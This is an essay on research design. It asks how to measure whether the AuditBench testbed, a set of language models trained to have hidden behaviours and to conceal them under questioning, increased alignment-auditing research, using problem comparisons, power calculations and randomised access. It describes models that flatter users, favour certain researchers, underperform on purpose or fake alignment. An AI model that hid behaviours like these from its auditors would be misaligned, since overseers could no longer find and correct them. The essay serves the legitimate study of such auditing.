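Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have known hidden behaviours and described them in *AuditBench*. Other researchers can use the models to test methods of alignment auditing, which means investigating an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote in their March 2026 release announcement that the lack of a standard testbed had been holding back work on automated auditing. If they were right, research on auditing should have grown faster after the release than it would have otherwise, but nobody seems to have tested this.

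### The models and their first users

AuditBench covers 14 behaviours. For example, one model flatters every user, and another praises everything Anthropic researchers show it but behaves normally with other people. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations that demonstrate it and with documents that describe it. The models often revealed their behaviour when questioned, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The researchers built these models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and made copies based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B.

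The hidden behaviours of AuditBench's models are known, so an auditor's claim to have found one can be checked. That is hard with an ordinary model, because nobody knows the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent various auditing tools and counted how often one of its ten guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool. They released the models, the training data, the agent and the evaluation software, so a newcomer can test a tool without training any models.

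Other teams soon used it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) introduced a way to make models report the behaviours they have learned and found that it beat all earlier tools on AuditBench. *WaXup* (2026) tested another method on the Qwen copies. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues trained a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and found that models that already had the behaviour picked it up more readily.

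These papers do not show that AuditBench caused more research. Kane and colleagues trained five models of their own with hidden behaviours, plus five for comparison, and used AuditBench as a further test. They would probably have written a paper without it, though with weaker evidence.

### Choosing the problems before counting the papers

The most practical unit of analysis is a research problem, meaning a narrow question that several groups work on. An analyst could list about 30 problems from reviews and research agendas published before AuditBench. Experts would then score how much a set of models with known hidden behaviours would help solve each problem.

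| Group | Examples | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Treated problems | Finding an unknown behaviour from a model's internal activity, getting a model to report what it has learned | AuditBench should help directly |
| Neighbouring problems | Detecting models that underperform on purpose, detecting models that fake good behaviour during training | Researchers may leave these for the treated problems |
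| Comparison problems | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model, resisting prompts that bypass safeguards | These show how much safety research grew anyway |

Work on all three groups should depend on open-weight models, so that better models help each group about equally. The study would count every paper on a treated problem, whether or not it uses AuditBench. Counting only the papers that use it would repeat the mistake that inflated the estimate for later Kinect entrants.

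AuditBench is already public, so experts who score the problems now may remember which ones became popular. As a check, the analyst could use a language model whose training data end before February 2026 to score the same list.

### What to count, and for how long

The main outcome would be the number of new papers, including preprints, on each problem. Researchers would check the classifier by hand in each period. The number of new entrants would show whether the testbed opened the field to more people. A new entrant could be defined as a last author with no earlier paper on that problem.

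A count of methods tested would include every auditing method that somebody has tried on models whose hidden behaviour is known, and it should also record how each was tested. *Introspection Adapters* used AuditBench's own agent, whereas *WaXup* asked each model a fixed set of 50 questions. A method that succeeds on one kind of test may fail on the other. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produce good evidence on their own often fail to help an agent.

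The last outcome is how many published results an independent team has tried to replicate, and how many of those held up. Before running their tests, Kane and colleagues set criteria for how clearly an AuditBench model had to show its behaviour, and they continued with the seven models that passed. Later users can use checks like this to decide which models to trust.

Methods and replications matter because publishing more papers does not necessarily mean better auditing. In AuditBench's tests, the agent's average success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The two types differed only in how they were trained. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that interpretability results on specially trained models depend strongly on how those models are trained. The study should therefore keep a separate count of methods that also work on models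 from outside AuditBench.

The AuditBench paper came out in February 2026, and the release post followed on 10 March. A reasonable follow-up period would be the two years from April 2026 to March 2028. One year would miss many projects by newcomers, who have to learn the methods first. After two years, researchers may well have moved on to newer models.

The baseline is harder to choose because other auditing tools came out shortly before AuditBench. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that runs automated test conversations with a model, and Anthropic (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. In between, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a single model with a concealed objective as a testbed for the same kind of research. The cleanest baseline is therefore the two years to September 2025, which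 leaves out the six months before April 2026.

With these dates, the study would estimate the combined effect of all these releases. To separate their effects, the analyst could search each paper's full text for the models it used. The search would need several names, because the release post says the smaller copies are based on Qwen3-32B and the paper says Qwen 3 14B.

### Earlier trends and displacement

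The parallel trends assumption is doubtful here. The model released in December 2025 was a copy of one from an experiment earlier that year, in which four teams of people had searched for a hidden objective. Interest in auditing was therefore probably already growing, which may be why people built AuditBench.

The usual check for an existing difference in trends is an event study with quarterly counts, but it would be weak here. If the treated problems had 60 papers in the two baseline years, that is seven or eight a quarter, and chance alone would typically move each count by nearly three. Counts this small could not reveal whether papers on the treated problems were already growing 2.3 percent a quarter faster than the others. Over the ten quarters between the midpoints of the two periods, that difference would produce a 25 percent relative gain even without AuditBench (1.023 to the tenth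 power is 1.25).

Differences in AI-assisted writing could also make the groups diverge, though probably by less. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that authors on the preprint server arXiv posted 36.2 percent more papers after they started using language models, relative to authors who had not. At that rate, if the share of authors using them were ten percentage points higher in one group, that group's output would rise by only 3 or 4 percent relative to the other's.

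To test for displacement, the analyst would compare the number of papers on the neighbouring problems with the number on the comparison problems. A relative fall in papers on the neighbouring problems would suggest that some of the new auditing papers had replaced other safety work. The losses may be spread too thinly to detect, so the study should also track individual researchers. It would list everyone who had published on a treated or neighbouring problem by September 2025 and count all their later papers, on any subject. If they write more about auditing but no more in total, they have changed topics. The list would leave out newcomers, but their earlier papers would show which fields they came from.

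### How many papers the study needs

Suppose papers on the treated problems rise from 60 to 90, and papers on the comparison problems from 300 to 360. The first group has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the second by 1.2, so the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or a 25 percent increase.

If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the variance of the logarithm of each count is about 1 divided by the count. The four variances add up:

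standard error of log(1.25) = √(1/60 + 1/90 + 1/300 + 1/360) = 0.18

The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.22. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95 percent interval from 0.87 to 1.79, so the data would be consistent with anything from a 13 percent loss to a 79 percent gain. If the true effect were 25 percent, a study of this size would have less than a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant result.

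For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the standard error can be at most the effect's logarithm divided by 2.8, or 0.08. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of papers, so the study would need (0.184/0.0797)² = 5.3 times as many papers in every group. The treated problems would have to go from about 320 papers to 480.

| Version of the study | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
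|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.18 | 0.87–1.79 |
| Unlimited comparison papers | 0.17 | 0.90–1.73 |
| Counts with twice the Poisson variance | 0.26 | 0.75–2.08 |
| 5.3 times as many papers in every group | 0.08 | 1.07–1.46 |

Adding comparison papers would barely reduce the variance, because about four fifths of it comes from the two smallest counts, 60 and 90. The analyst needs more papers on the treated problems, and there may not be enough.

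The third row is probably closer to reality than the first. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) notes that scientists' productivity is highly skewed, so a few prolific groups can change a total substantially. With twice the Poisson variance, the study would need almost 11 times as many papers. Even with that many, it could not separate AuditBench's effect from that of another event that affected all the treated problems at once, because AuditBench is a single release.

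Pooling several testbeds would provide more papers and more events. The Center for Open Science (COS), a non-profit, is doing something similar for peer review with *The Registered Revisions Project*. Each participating journal runs its own randomised trial to a common design, and COS will combine the results. Funders of alignment testbeds could likewise agree on common outcomes and dates.

### Lotteries and staggered releases

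A funder that plans ahead can randomise part of the access to the testbed, so that the study doesn't have to assume parallel trends. Randomisation can also overturn earlier findings. According to *Amplifying the Impact of Open Access* (2015), early studies found that free access to papers raised their citations, but later experiments found small effects or none.

The simplest method is a lottery for a resource that is already scarce, such as computing time. The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes in the usual format, five times as much as those of a Qwen copy. *WaXup* used the Qwen copies, as did Kane and colleagues, which suggests that the cost of computing affects what people do with AuditBench. If more qualified people apply for computing time than a funder can support, the funder can draw the winners at random and follow everyone who applied.

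Suppose 20 percent of applicants would publish a paper on hidden behaviours without the computing time and 30 percent would with it. The lottery would need about 290 winners and 290 losers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Reaching that number would probably take several rounds of applications.

A developer could also release parts of a testbed in random order. For AuditBench, that could have meant publishing the models for seven randomly chosen behaviours first and the rest six months later. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven behaviours from 14, enough for a permutation test.

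Thompson and Hanley (2018), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, ran an experiment like this. They paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not cover. They published a random half in January 2015 and held back the rest until the experiment ended. To make the halves alike, they randomised within groups of articles by the same author on similar subjects. Then they measured how closely the wording of later journal papers resembled that of each article.

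Journal papers became more similar to the published Wikipedia articles and less similar to the others. Thompson and Hanley roughly estimate that each Wikipedia article influenced about 250 scientific papers. This result concerns the content of papers and doesn't show that scientists wrote more of them. *A Map of Science in Wikipedia* (2021) cites another trial, which added evidence on schizophrenia treatments to random pages and found no significant change in how often people opened the full texts.

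Staggering the release works less well for a testbed than for an encyclopedia because the models in a testbed can replace one another. A researcher with a new auditing tool will test it on whichever seven behaviours are available. More papers would use the early models, but most of those papers would have been written anyway. A staggered release is therefore better for testing whether having a model of a behaviour improves methods for finding it than for testing whether the testbed leads to more papers.

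A staggered release can be criticised for delaying research. If all 14 behaviours are equally useful, holding back half of them for six months loses as much as delaying the whole testbed by three months. If a testbed really is what a field lacks, that is a lot to lose for an estimate. A lottery for computing time avoids this loss, because the funder could not have supported everyone anyway. But a staggered release also allows a fair test of new methods, because developers can tune a method on the first seven behaviours and then test it on the other seven, which nobody has seen.

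### When users share what they get

Participants may also share what they receive. In the computing lottery, suppose one loser in five borrows time from a winner and benefits as much as winners do. The losers' publication rate would rise from 20 to 22 percent, and the estimated effect would fall from 10 percentage points to 8.

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, used a ban to control sharing. They randomly divided 733 members of TopCoder, a programming contest site, into three groups and gave them two weeks to write a program for analysing genetic sequences. One group could see and reuse every solution its members submitted. In another, nobody could see anyone else's work, and the organisers threatened to disqualify anyone who made contact outside the site. The third group switched from secrecy to openness halfway through.

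Where solutions were open, fewer people took part, put in less effort and tried a narrower range of approaches, but they got better results at lower cost. A shared testbed might similarly narrow research if everyone works on the same 14 behaviours, so a study should count different approaches as well as papers.

Each set of rules had only one group, so a single brilliant early solution could have influenced everyone in the open group. The open group also had different prizes, since half of its prize money went to people whose code the winners had reused.

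A funder can't stop researchers from talking to each other for two years, but it could randomise whole laboratories instead of individuals, since most sharing probably happens within them. If each laboratory has five members and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.2, the study would need 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many participants. It also helps to randomise a resource that recipients can't share without having less for themselves, such as computing time rather than a downloadable model.

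### Randomised support when downloads are free

Anyone can download AuditBench, so nobody can now withhold it. But many people who could use it will not, because they lack machines, time or practice. A funder can help a random half of them by offering hosted copies of the models, a training course or an engineer's help. Everyone still has access, but the random offer influences who uses it. Economists call this a randomised encouragement design.

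Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, ran an experiment of this kind on 31,020 recent preprints. They chose about half at random and emailed the authors a link to AI-generated comments on their paper. They did not contact the other authors. Within a month, the first group had posted 12.55 percent more revisions than the second. Among authors who had made little use of language models before, the models wrote an estimated 15.0 percent of the text in the first group's new abstracts over the next year, compared with 14.2 percent in the second group's.

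The 12.55 percent increase amounts to only 0.005 more revisions per paper, because few authors revise a preprint in any given month. Detecting it took more than 15,000 papers in each group. A testbed study can't recruit that many people, so it needs stronger support and a more common outcome. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the email itself may have reminded authors to revise, whatever the comments said.

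In a hypothetical example, a funder finds 400 researchers interested in auditing and offers support to 200 of them, chosen at random. Half of those offered support use the testbed, compared with 20 percent of the others. Later, 26 percent of those offered support publish on hidden behaviours, compared with 20 percent of the others.

effect of using the testbed = (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.20

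As with lenient patent examiners, the division assumes that the whole 6-point gain came from the 30 percent who used the testbed only because of the offer. The result is also just as sensitive to chance. With 200 people in each group, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 47.

More generous support would make the estimate much more precise. The study would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point effect among these users. It would need about 205 in each group if the support were good enough to raise use from 20 to 80 percent.

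The offer must also affect publication only through use of the testbed. This rules out general computing credits, which people could spend on other projects. Hosted copies of AuditBench's models are safer. A course might teach skills that help with other projects, so the funder could give the other group a course of the same length on a different subject. If the funder only wants to know whether the support is worth paying for, it can use the 6-point difference directly, and this requirement doesn't apply.

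The experiment can't show what would have happened if AuditBench had never existed. People who would have downloaded it anyway do not affect the estimate, and they may be the ones who benefit most.

### Registering the study in advance

Whichever design a funder chooses, it should publish the plan before anyone counts the papers. The plan would name the problems and their scores, the dates, the classifier, the main outcome and the statistical test. If the testbed has no effect and the study measures four independent outcomes, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one will be significant at the 5 percent level, and an analyst who is free to choose the main outcome afterwards can report that one.

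A registered plan can also include a rule for when part of an experiment is too weak to be informative. Thompson and Hanley ran their experiment with 45 econometrics articles as well as the chemistry articles, but the econometrics articles got less than a thirtieth as many views. They judged that half of the experiment too weak to be informative and moved it to an appendix. Their reason is sensible and they disclosed it, but readers can't know whether they would have done the same with a striking result. Registering a minimum number of views would have removed that doubt. For a testbed, the rule could be a minimum number of downloads or of groups using it.

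Funders could write such plans into their grants. *Science agencies need metascience units*, from the US think tank IFP, proposes that agencies set up units to run experiments on their own procedures, such as how they review applications. These units could also run lotteries for computing time. It is too late to randomise AuditBench's release, but an analyst could still register the comparison of research problems, since most of the period to March 2028 lies ahead.
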